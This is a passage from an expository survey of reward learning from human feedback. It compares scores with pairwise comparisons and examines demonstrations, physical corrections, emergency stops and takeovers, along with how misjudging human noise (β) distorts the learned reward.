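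Comparisons are less attractive when there are many items, because a score places an item against all the others, while a comparison directly measures only the gap between two items. With dozens of similar items and pairs spread evenly across them, a comparison with 1.13 times the noise of a score is worth about one score instead of two.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shah and colleagues proved a more general result about the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest set of true values. They considered d items and n answers, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. With scores, the average squared error per item is

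σ² × d / n.

With comparisons, it lies between

0.0008κ × τ² × d / n and (5/κ²) × τ² × d / n,

where κ depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the comparison noise. If all values lie between −B and B, κ is p(1 − p) for the largest possible gap, 2B.

The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers, for both one-bit answers and full numbers, so a method that is ahead with many answers stays ahead with more. It was not obvious that one-bit answers would improve as fast as full numbers. Both errors also grow with d in the same way, so the choice between the methods depends on the noise and the spread of values.

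The theorem is much less useful for finding the noise level at which comparisons become better than scores. If values lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison noise is 2, κ is 0.13, and the two bounds are about 0.0001 and 281 times τ²d/n. The theorem can then guarantee that comparisons are better only if the score noise is above 33, and that scores are better only if it is below 0.02. Nearly every real task falls between these limits, where the theorem doesn't establish which is better. The information calculation puts the crossover near 2 when there are many items.

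*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a broader family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. It confirms that the choice between scores and comparisons doesn't depend on the number of items or answers, but leaves the exact boundary between the two open.

They also showed that the choice of pairs matters. Comparing every item with every other works well, and so does comparing each with one shared reference item. In a chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, errors build up from link to link. With ten times as many items and the same number of answers, the total squared error grows about 100-fold in the first two designs and at least 1,000-fold in the chain.

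The 2015 paper gives different error rates from the 2014 paper for some of the seven crowd tasks described earlier. Typed distances put pairs of cities in the wrong order 20% of the time rather than 46%, and scores did slightly better than comparisons on taglines (42% error against 44%). Comparisons therefore have a less consistent advantage in the 2015 figures.

Choosing pairs as the answers come in can reduce the loss of information at large gaps. If each new item is compared with a reference item close to its current estimated value, the comparisons stay near the 64% level. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) describes a procedure of this kind for general measurements. In the long run, it needs only 1.57 times as many samples as full measurements would, whatever the true value. The paper also proves that no method can be this efficient for every true value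 if none of its yes-or-no questions depend on earlier answers.

### When people bend the scale

Both models assume that scores are right on average. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's average ratings distort the true rewards but keep the options in the right order. In the main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a reward of 0.1 gets an average rating of 0.01, and 0.9 gets 0.81.

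With enough such ratings, the algorithm can still identify the best option, but poor options receive nearly the same rating. To tell a reward of 0.1 from a reward of 0, the algorithm has to detect a difference of 0.01 in the ratings. In the worst case, the learned policy's shortfall therefore shrinks with the fourth root of the number of ratings instead of the square root. Halving the shortfall then takes 16 times as many ratings, rather than the usual 4 times.

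The problem can be worse when some options have few ratings. Ji and colleagues analysed a standard cautious algorithm that marks down such options. If the noise produces more extreme ratings than the algorithm allows for, a rarely rated bad option can still look best. In some problems, the expected gap between the algorithm's choice and the best option never disappears, however many ratings there are.

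Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model avoid both problems, and the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. But this result assumes that people distort the reward when they rate but not when they compare. Ji and colleagues therefore also analysed people who compare the distorted rewards. For a choice between two options with average ratings between 0 and 1, they proved that the number of ratings needed is less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons. Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever σ is 2 or less, and a σ of 2 is twice the width of the scale.

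Even this version assumes a noisy judge. With rewards between 0 and 1, the judge in the paper's Bradley–Terry formula prefers the best possible option to the worst only 73% of the time. Learning from a steadier person might take fewer comparisons than the theorem implies.

Comparisons therefore have no mathematical advantage. If they work better, it is because people distort them less or give them more steadily. Ji and colleagues think people do, because comparison-based methods have been so successful in practice. That is weak evidence, since a method can succeed for many reasons. Direct measurements of how people answer are better evidence, but the results vary by task.

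Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, make an even stronger case for scores. They let every reviewer distort the scale in a different and unknown way, as long as each keeps items in the right order. They prove that even then the scores always add useful information beyond the order, contrary to what many researchers believed.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give paper A 0.9 and paper B 0.7, while a strict one would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer gets one of the two papers at random. A ranking of one paper contains no information, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is also right only half the time. But the gap between the scores is larger when the better paper, A, gets the higher score (0.9 against 0.1) than when B does (0.7 against 0.3). A method therefore does better than chance if it picks the higher-scored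 paper with a probability that rises with the gap. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, it is right 54% of the time.

The gain from using scores instead of rankings is small, and it depends on careful reviewers. Wang and Shah note that hurried crowdworkers may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and that they often find rankings easier and faster to give.

Newer theory shows that scores can also provide some of the benefits of comparisons. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether an algorithm that has scores should learn from the scores themselves or from the differences between them. In their model, a prompt can shift the scores of all its responses. For example, a person bored by a long medical question might mark every answer to it two points lower. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes this shift.

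If the algorithm chooses from a finite list of possible reward functions, the guarantee for score differences drops the error caused by shifts in a rater's scoring. For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, neither differences nor raw scores are always better. Subtraction removes the bias but can increase the random error, especially if the responses to each prompt have similar features, so differences are the better choice only when the shifts are large. A team doesn't need to collect comparisons just to cancel out a rater's mood, provided the same mood affected all the responses to a prompt.

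### Where the errors fall

A single figure for noise also doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft using only comparisons, without a reward model, and deliberately corrupted about a quarter of the answers. Agents trained on correct answers reached an average return of 262, compared with 258 when the errors were concentrated on near-ties and 70 when they were spread evenly across all pairs.

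Mistakes about near-ties do little harm because the two attempts are almost equally good. Random flips also reverse the clear cases, and at a rate of 25% they halve the average learning signal. A second version of the method, which also learned to predict comparisons from the situations the agents were in, still reached 259 with random flips, so the damage depends on the algorithm as well as the errors.

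People can also split almost evenly between two answers because they overlooked a large difference. In the model in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, halving attention that is already low cuts the information in a comparison to about a quarter. If people pick the better answer 55% of the time, identifying it with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 82 comparisons. If halving their attention lowers their accuracy to 52.5%, it takes at least 325.

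Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is best, B second and C worst. People look carefully only when comparing B with C, so B beats C 88% of the time, while A beats each of the others just 60% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its score so much.

The same paper tested how well a single value per item fits real comparisons, using 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots. Circular patterns, which no set of values can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, measured as squared log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The single-value model is therefore wrong, but only slightly for these votes, which average over many people and prompts.

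### Measure both before choosing

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on questions with known answers, and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough. The information calculation gives a rough idea of how low that is. The pilot should use pairs with gaps typical of the real task, and the team should check how often each method orders them correctly. If scores are right 60% of the time, one comparison gives more information about the size of the gap than two scores do once comparisons are right about 63% of the time. That threshold rises to about 77% if scores are right 70% of the time, and to 85% if scores are right 75% of the time.

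A pilot needs roughly 300 answers of each kind to tell 70% accuracy from 77% with reasonable confidence. Where nobody knows the right answers, a team can repeat questions, but this measures only random error.

Yu ran such a test on two language models judging the spacecraft's flights. Their scores put pairs in the right order 55–57% of the time, counting ties as half right. Their direct comparisons did so 65–66% of the time, which is well above the threshold. The stronger model was slightly worse at scoring because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of its pairs were tied.

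The pilot also has to include the pairs that the judge will see in training. In another experiment, Yu wanted the spacecraft to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of pairs that differed in this way. But an untrained agent crashes almost every time, so the judge mostly had to compare crashes, using descriptions that left out the craft's speed. At the end of all five training runs, the agent still crashed in every episode. After Yu added speed and leg contact to the descriptions, the agents learned to prefer the left side but landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for agents trained on error-free comparisons. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes.

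## What do demonstrations, corrections and stops reveal, and how well do people give them?

Besides scoring or comparing a robot's attempts, people can guide its arm along a path, push it aside partway through a motion, or hit the emergency stop. These physical actions don't come with a score or comparison, so an algorithm can get a reward from them only by assuming something about why the person acted.

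### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually a demonstration, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour a good choice. For example, if someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug around a colleague, even though the detour takes longer, they probably care how close the mug comes to the colleague.

The robot could also copy the movements without working out a reward, but it would then make the same detour around an empty chair if the colleague sat somewhere else. A robot that has learned how much distance matters can plan a new path.

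Many rewards fit the same behaviour, though. A reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration, because it makes all paths equally good. Algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among rewards. Some early ones looked for a reward under which the demonstrated path scores higher than the alternatives, and penalised cases where it didn't. Later ones allow for human error by assuming that people usually choose good paths, and calculate how likely the demonstration would be under each possible reward.

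### Every action as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extended this probabilistic approach from demonstrations to almost anything a person might do around a robot. Their framework, reward-rational choice, assumes that the person picks one option from a set, perhaps without noticing that they are choosing. The designer has to specify what the options were and which robot trajectory each one stands for. The person then picks option c with probability

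P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, r gives the return of that trajectory, and the sum runs over all the options c′. If the rationality coefficient β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. Suppose a designer knows only that people settle for options that fall short of the best one by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions consistent with this, the formula gives the one that assumes the least beyond it. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β.

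An invented example shows how the same formula handles a demonstration, a push and a stop. A robot arm can carry a mug along three paths that differ in length and in how close they come to a person. Lengths and distances are in units of 10 centimetres. The return is 10 for delivering the mug, minus the length of the path, plus w times the closest distance to the person. The robot doesn't know w, which is how much extra length the person would accept for one more unit of distance. Without the 10 for delivery, staying still would earn a higher return than delivering the mug.

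| Path | Length | Closest distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 2 | 2w |
| Middle | 12 | 4 | 4w − 2 |
| Wide | 16 | 6 | 6w − 6 |
| Direct, but stopped early | 4 | 5 | 5w − 4 |

Suppose the person demonstrates the middle path. The options are all the paths they could have shown, here the three complete ones. Someone who always chooses the best path would show the middle one only if w is between 1 and 2. The direct path is better if w is below 1, and the wide path is better if w is above 2. A real arm has infinitely many possible paths, so algorithms must approximate the sum in the formula, for instance by sampling paths.

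Suppose the robot arm is following the direct path and the person pushes it away from themselves. Jeon and colleagues smoothly bend the rest of the path to fit the arm's new position at that moment, keep both ends fixed, and treat the result as the trajectory the push stands for. If this gives the middle path and the options include pushes of every strength, the person could have pushed the arm out to the wide path but didn't, so w is again between 1 and 2. A simpler reading compares only the new path with the old one, so the push implies that w is above 1 but sets no upper limit.

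A person with an emergency stop can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the arm stays where it is for the remaining time, and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. Stopping is better than the direct path if 5w − 4 is more than 2w, so w must be above 1.33. This minimum is higher than the one from the push because someone who stops the arm also gives up the delivery.

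The next table shows how likely each value of w is after one piece of feedback, if 0.5, 1.5 and 3 were equally likely beforehand. Setting β to 1 allows for human error.

| What the person does | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the middle path | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| Pushes the arm from the direct to the middle path, when any push was possible | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| The same push, when the only alternative was the direct path | 14% | 37% | 50% |
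| Stops the arm on the direct path | 4% | 37% | 59% |

The robot infers different rewards from the same push depending on which options the designer lists, so a wrong list can teach it a wrong reward.

### Why demonstrations lead early and comparisons late

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used this framework to measure how much each type of feedback narrows down the reward. They simulated an error-free teacher in a small grid with two kinds of floor cell. The reward has one weight for each kind, so every possible reward is a point in a disk, and each piece of feedback can cut away part of the disk. A smaller remaining region means the agent has learned more.

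With five answers of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. The order was the same for every number of answers tested, from 1 to 20. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge, and it took about 15 comparisons to come close to that. Corrections and stops levelled off while much larger regions remained.

With unlimited answers the order changes. Comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

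Demonstrations quickly narrow down the possible rewards because each one implies many comparisons. The teacher could have gone another way at every point along the path, so the agent learns that the chosen route was at least as good as each alternative. In Larian and colleagues' model, an answer of any other feedback type establishes only that one trajectory is at least as good as another.

But demonstrations show only that the best path beats the others, not how the others rank among themselves. In the mug example, however many times the person demonstrates the middle path, w could still be anywhere between 1 and 2. If the person compares the other two paths, the robot learns whether w is above or below 1.5, the value at which the wide path becomes better than the direct one.

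A teacher with unlimited comparisons can therefore convey everything that demonstrations convey, by comparing the best path with each alternative, and can also rank the inferior paths. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, ranking enough different paths narrows down the weights. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a smaller region of possible weights than any of the other three types, except in environments where the extra rankings add nothing. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a perfect judge's comparisons reveal only the order of the items, because that finding involved only a few items.

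Corrections eventually reveal more than demonstrations for a similar reason. A person can change a terrible path into a merely bad one, which ranks two inferior paths, though both must start from the same place. A stop only compares a path with a shortened version of itself, so it can't reveal the value of features that the robot didn't encounter on that path.

In the room with the mug, the middle path is best whether or not w is above 1.5. But if the choice in another room is between a path of length 10 at a distance of 2 and one of length 13 at a distance of 4, the longer path is better only if w is above 1.5. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave uncertainty about the reward that only feedback in another environment can resolve.

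They therefore designed an algorithm that first picks informative environments and then picks questions within them. When the algorithm made these choices, all four types of feedback produced rewards that worked almost perfectly in new layouts. In a maze with pools of lava, however, it needed 12 layouts on average to teach with stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

In the same maze, when the researchers picked questions at random, stops taught the agent more than comparisons did, contrary to the usual order. Lava was by far the most important part of the reward. The simulated teacher tended to stop the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. An emergency stop in a real kitchen may have the same advantage, since people press it when something serious is about to happen.

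Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Both papers count answers but ignore how long each one takes. Larian and colleagues also assume a perfect teacher, but real people find demonstrations much harder to give.

### Showing a robot what to do

In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues asked eight people to teach a robot arm three tasks: dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. Each person taught every task in three ways, by guiding the arm by hand, steering it with a joystick, and moving their own hand in front of a sensor while the robot followed. The robot then replayed each of the 168 demonstrations, usually at least three times.

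| | Guided by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| Average demonstration, peg | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Average demonstration, probe | 20 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Average demonstration, cable | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Mental demand (1 to 7, lower is better) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
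| Frustration (1 to 7, lower is better) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The joystick did best on the peg task, where the arm mostly had to move in straight lines and reach down from above. It was much slower when people also had to turn the gripper, because they had to split one natural movement into separate commands for shifting and rotating, and think about which button did what. The joystick took the least physical effort. Hand gestures worked less well when the sensor lost track of the hand.

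Everyone found guiding the arm by hand easiest, but even then about four in ten cable replays failed. One difficulty with hand guidance is that the person has to think about the whole arm, not just the gripper. They can complete one movement but leave the joints in a position that makes the next one awkward.

Most failures came from slips in execution, such as a loose grip, a badly aligned probe or a missing last step. People rarely misunderstood the task. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible paths may therefore wrongly infer from a wobble near the fixture that the person wanted the arm there.

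The study is small, and it measured whether the robot could repeat a recording, not whether it could learn a reward from one. Its demonstration times still allow a rough check on Larian and colleagues' ranking. Christiano and colleagues' participants took three to five seconds for each comparison of short clips, so 15 comparisons would take about a minute. A clean hand-guided demonstration takes about 20 seconds, so it would still narrow down the reward faster. A cable demonstration by joystick or gesture takes at least a minute, so it would have no clear advantage even if it were perfect, and about half of those demonstrations failed on replay.

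### Playing it safe at a yellow light

Even with full control of the movement, a person can fail to demonstrate the best behaviour. Bıyık's *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans* describes demonstrations as "unreliable in a surprisingly large number of domains", including driving, which people think they do reasonably well.

The evidence on driving comes from *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020). In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, but if they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The light turned red 95% of the time in some questions, which made stopping the better choice, and 5% of the time in others, which made accelerating better on average.

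Most people chose to stop in both cases. A majority did so whether they knew the exact odds, saw that 19 of 380 earlier cars had met a red light, or had no information, and whether they had eight seconds or as long as they liked. When one option was far better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time, so they weren't answering carelessly.

Kwon and colleagues found the same caution in a task with a real robot arm. Ten people used it to build towers of cups and tried to score as many points as possible. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

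The difference between 20 and 21 points is a tiny loss, and someone who accepts it because they dislike risk isn't making a mistake. But their choice is a problem for an algorithm that uses the standard choice formula with average points as the reward. However noisy the algorithm assumes people are, the formula never makes the option with the lower average more likely than the other, so the highest probability it can give this choice is 50%. If the algorithm is learning the reward, it may conclude that these drivers hardly mind a late return. More demonstrations from equally cautious drivers would only strengthen that conclusion.

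People are therefore least reliable when the options are close in value and the outcome is uncertain. Much of ordinary driving is like this, though a survey of imagined choices is only indirect evidence of how people drive.

### Learning from a push

Corrections ask less of people than full demonstrations, since the robot does most of the work and the person changes only what bothers them. Losey and colleagues turn each push into a change in the reward while the robot is still moving. After bending the path to fit the push, the robot compares the features of the new path with those of the old one and updates each weight:

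new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the robot's path),

where α sets how fast the robot learns. If the mug is further from the person on the pushed path, distance gets a higher weight. In the earlier example, suppose the robot starts with w at 0.5, α is 0.3, and the weight on path length is fixed. A push from the direct path to the middle one adds 2 units of distance, so w rises to 1.1. The middle path is now the best, and the robot follows it without further pushing.

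The robot then replans the rest of the task with the new weights. In a simulation where the arm had to keep coffee away from a laptop, the arm avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in response to each push, without updating the reward, needed more pushes and more effort from the simulated person.

Ten people then tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. The robot began each task with a wrong reward, so it tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. People needed significantly less time and force to correct the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it gave way to each push and then returned to its old path. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one person said that a hard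 push sometimes seemed to switch it into another mode.

A robot that ignores pushes is a weak baseline, and only one reward weight was wrong in each task. The researchers also showed participants the path they were supposed to want. This let the researchers measure errors exactly, but it removed the uncertainty people have about their own preferences.

Someone who presses a robot's arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot then learns that they like tilted cups. Losey and colleagues tried to prevent this by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a study with 12 people, they compared this method with updating all the weights.

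When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate reward by changing one weight at a time. People made fewer corrections that moved a weight in the wrong direction, and they reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When only the height was wrong, this method made the robot better at leaving the angle unchanged but worse at learning the height. The amount of pushing did not differ significantly between the methods in either task.

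Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together, because they are often connected. For example, someone might press the arm down, tilting the cup, and then straighten the cup. The first push alone suggests that they want the cup tilted, but the two pushes together suggest that they want it low and upright.

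### When the person takes the controls

Many recent robots learn from takeovers, in which a supervisor steers the robot for a few seconds during practice and then hands back control. A takeover is like a stop followed by a short demonstration. Physical Intelligence's RECAP, for example, learns from both takeovers and success labels.

Takeovers can speed up learning considerably. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that raised its success rate on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% in 200 attempts, using rewards from a model trained to judge progress from images. When people also intervened, the robot learned 50% more efficiently and succeeded in up to 100% of attempts.

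Systems differ in which part of the takeover they learn from. The method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) has no reward function. Every 0.2 seconds it records the robot's proposed action and, if the person has taken over, the person's action. It learns a policy from those records. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins. Since RLIF treats the takeover itself as a sign that the robot was doing badly, the person doesn't have to steer well afterwards.

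When people take over from a robot, they often don't choose the best actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people as they supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers had trained a strong reference policy for each task, which they used to estimate how good each action was. People's actions during takeovers were worse than both the reference policy's actions and those in their own full demonstrations. One likely reason is that a takeover starts wherever the robot has got stuck, while a demonstrator can start from a convenient position.

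The timing of takeovers also differed from what many algorithms assume. The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. People stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while or had started to lose progress. If people time takeovers this way, an algorithm that attributes a takeover to the last action before it will often pick the wrong action, much as COACH can credit a late key press to the wrong action.

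Teegavarapu and colleagues built their own method, Q-OIL, around these findings. It adds a bonus to the actions a person takes during a takeover, which encourages the robot to try similar ones, but it still judges the results by the task's own reward. Standard algorithms pass value back from each action to those that led to it, so with the bonus the robot could easily learn to get stuck in order to receive help. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the other leaves it out and supplies the value of future situations. The bonus matters less as the robot improves and people take over less.

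Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. The trained policy often solved a task differently from its supervisor, for instance by gripping an object from the other side. Both ways worked, but a robot that had to copy its supervisor would have had to mix two incompatible solutions.

Takeovers are even harder with humanoid robots, because the operator has to control a whole body and two dexterous hands. According to *ROVE* (2026), operators' movements are often hesitant or inefficient and sometimes wrong, and a robot trained on them as expert examples learns the same faults. ROVE instead learns to estimate the value of each stretch of behaviour, whether it came from the robot or the person, and uses these estimates to improve the policy.

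*BEE* (2026) found that people's corrections were consistent along some dimensions of movement and variable along others. For example, someone lining up a plug might always bring it to the same height but at different speeds. BEE keeps the robot close to what the human did along the consistent dimensions and lets it find its own solution along the others. On three real tasks and one simulated one, it succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

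### What people leave uncorrected

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that learning only to avoid takeovers usually doesn't determine how a robot should behave, because many policies would never provoke a takeover and some are much better than others. In the mug example, a person who pushes the arm off the direct path might allow both the middle and the wide path, so a robot that learns only to avoid pushes wouldn't learn to prefer the middle path, which is shorter. The paper therefore combines takeovers with what the robot's earlier policy did well, and proves that its method improves on that policy.

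The absence of a takeover is also hard to interpret. *MILE* (2025) models when people step in, and its formula includes both the effort of doing so and what they expect the robot to do, because they have to decide before they see its next action. Someone may take over from a robot that was about to succeed, leave a failing one alone because they trust it too much, or notice a small fault and decide that it isn't worth the effort of stepping in.

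## What goes wrong when the learner misjudges how people answer?

Like takeovers, other kinds of feedback can have more than one explanation. To infer a reward from any comparison, demonstration, push or stop, the learner needs a model of how the person answers. If that model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward even from honest feedback.

Most of these models contain the rationality coefficient β, which designers often set to 1 without checking.

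### One slip against two good answers

Suppose a robot that carries coffee is considering two possible rewards, one in which the person mainly wants the mug kept upright and another in which they mainly want it delivered fast. The first is correct.

The person makes three comparisons, each between two clips. In two of them, the clip they choose is better by 0.5 under the first reward and worse by 0.5 under the second. The third choice is a mistake, such as a misclick, and the chosen clip is worse by 3 under the first reward and better by 3 under the second.

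With the Bradley–Terry formula, each answer multiplies the odds of the first reward by exp(β × gap), where the gap is positive if the answer fits that reward and negative if it doesn't. If the two rewards were equally likely at the start, the odds for the first are now

exp(β × (0.5 + 0.5 − 3)) = exp(−2β).

If β is 0.3, the odds of the correct reward are about 0.55 to 1, so the robot leans slightly towards the wrong one. If β is 5, the odds are about 0.00005 to 1, and the robot is practically certain of the wrong reward.

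With β at 0.3, a person picks the worse of two clips that differ by 3 about 29% of the time. With β at 5, the chance is about 3 in 10 million, so the formula makes it far more likely that the other two answers were the mistakes.

Four more answers like the first two would bring the odds back to even in both cases. Until then, the robot with the high β acts confidently on the wrong reward, and the slip outweighs whatever else the designer knew. If the first reward had started with odds of 4 to 1, it would still be ahead by 2.2 to 1 at a β of 0.3, but far behind at a β of 5.

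### Why two kinds of feedback make it worse

If the robot learns only from comparisons and has plenty of them, a wrong β matters little, because it only rescales the reward without changing the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that the same holds for demonstrations that follow the standard choice formula, provided the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action.

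Adding a second kind of feedback removes this protection. Say someone compares clips carefully, with a β of 2, but steers the robot badly in demonstrations, with a β of 0.2. If the algorithm assumes a β of 1 for both, each demonstration counts ten times as much as it should relative to a comparison.

Suppose ten comparisons each favour the right reward by 0.2, and one clumsy demonstration, treated as a choice between two routes, favours the wrong reward by 3. With the correct coefficients, 2 for comparisons and 0.2 for the demonstration, the odds for the right reward are exp(2 × 2 − 0.2 × 3), or about 30 to 1. If the learner uses 1 for both, the odds are exp(2 − 3), so the wrong reward looks almost three times as likely. Rescaling the reward can't fix this, because the comparisons would fit best with all rewards doubled, and the demonstrations with all rewards divided by five.

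### Measuring how noisy people are

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether measuring β for each type of feedback is worthwhile. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and stops in a grid of 100 coloured tiles. The tiles came in four colours, and the robot didn't know how much each colour was worth.

In a calibration phase, the simulated person answered five questions for each of four rewards that the robot knew. The robot chose the β that made those answers most likely, then used it to interpret five answers about the unknown reward. The researchers compared this estimated β with a β of 1 and with the true β.

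When the answers were very noisy, the robot behaved much better with the measured β than with a β of 1, and almost the same as with the true β. When people were more accurate than the robot assumed, a β of 1 did little harm. Overestimating people's accuracy is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

They also give a mathematical reason. If a person never makes mistakes, no other reward fits their answers better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person ever chooses something worse than the best option, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows, as it did after the mistake with the mug.

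Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers had made the demonstration controls slippery, so that demonstrating was much harder than comparing. For each reward, they estimated β from the person's answers about the other four. Using these estimates improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to perfect. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

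The study is small, and its design guaranteed that no single β would suit both types. Calibration also requires people to answer according to a reward that someone else has given them. This is easy with coloured tiles but harder when the reward concerns how close a robot may come to their face.

### When comparisons overtake demonstrations

Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations from a perfect teacher narrow down the reward fastest at first. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β, even when people are equally rational in every type. The best demonstration question taught the robot more than the best comparison when β was high, but less when β was low.

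Someone who demonstrates almost at random could do a huge number of things, most of which fit all the candidate rewards about equally well. A comparison has only two options, and the robot can pick two that the candidate rewards rank differently, so even a noisy answer carries some information. In a small artificial example, the more informative type of feedback switched between comparisons and demonstrations at a β of about 1, but that threshold isn't general because the meaning of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

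A common method starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. If the person can barely control the robot, this method starts with the less useful type of feedback.

### Errors that lean one way

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose errors follow a pattern instead of being random. Some looked only a short way ahead, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moment, and some overestimated the chance of good luck.

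When the demonstrations came from people who were short-sighted and fixated on intense moments, the robot missed 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour if it assumed a β of 1. It missed 11% with a measured β and 5% with an exact model of the two biases. Each average is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points, but the results suggest that a lower β can compensate for much of a bias by making the robot give the answers less weight.

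Calibrating β didn't help with optimists, because the value that suited them best changed from one reward to another and so didn't carry over. When the optimism was strong, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally badly.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong kind of error did far more harm than the errors themselves. For example, someone who plans at most four steps ahead might walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot using the standard formula would infer that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. A robot whose model included the person's four-step limit wouldn't draw that conclusion.

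### What people judge a clip by

The usual formula for comparisons also assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the door. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both add up to −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random.

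*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge segments by their regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part, this is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the best return the robot could still get from a situation. If the robot starts four steps from the door, V(start) is −4. After two steps forward V(end) is −2, so the regret is 0. After two steps back V(end) is −6, and the regret is 4. The formula for choices stays the same, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

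To test this, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the rules. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret describes those choices better than summed reward does, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

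Rewards learned with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set had about 90 answers or fewer. With 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to improve the summed-reward formula's results, and without those pairs it did worse than a van driving at random.

Judging behaviour by regret is harder for people, because they have to recognise good behaviour before seeing how it turns out. That is reasonable to expect of someone watching a van on a small map, but less so of a novice watching an expert play chess.

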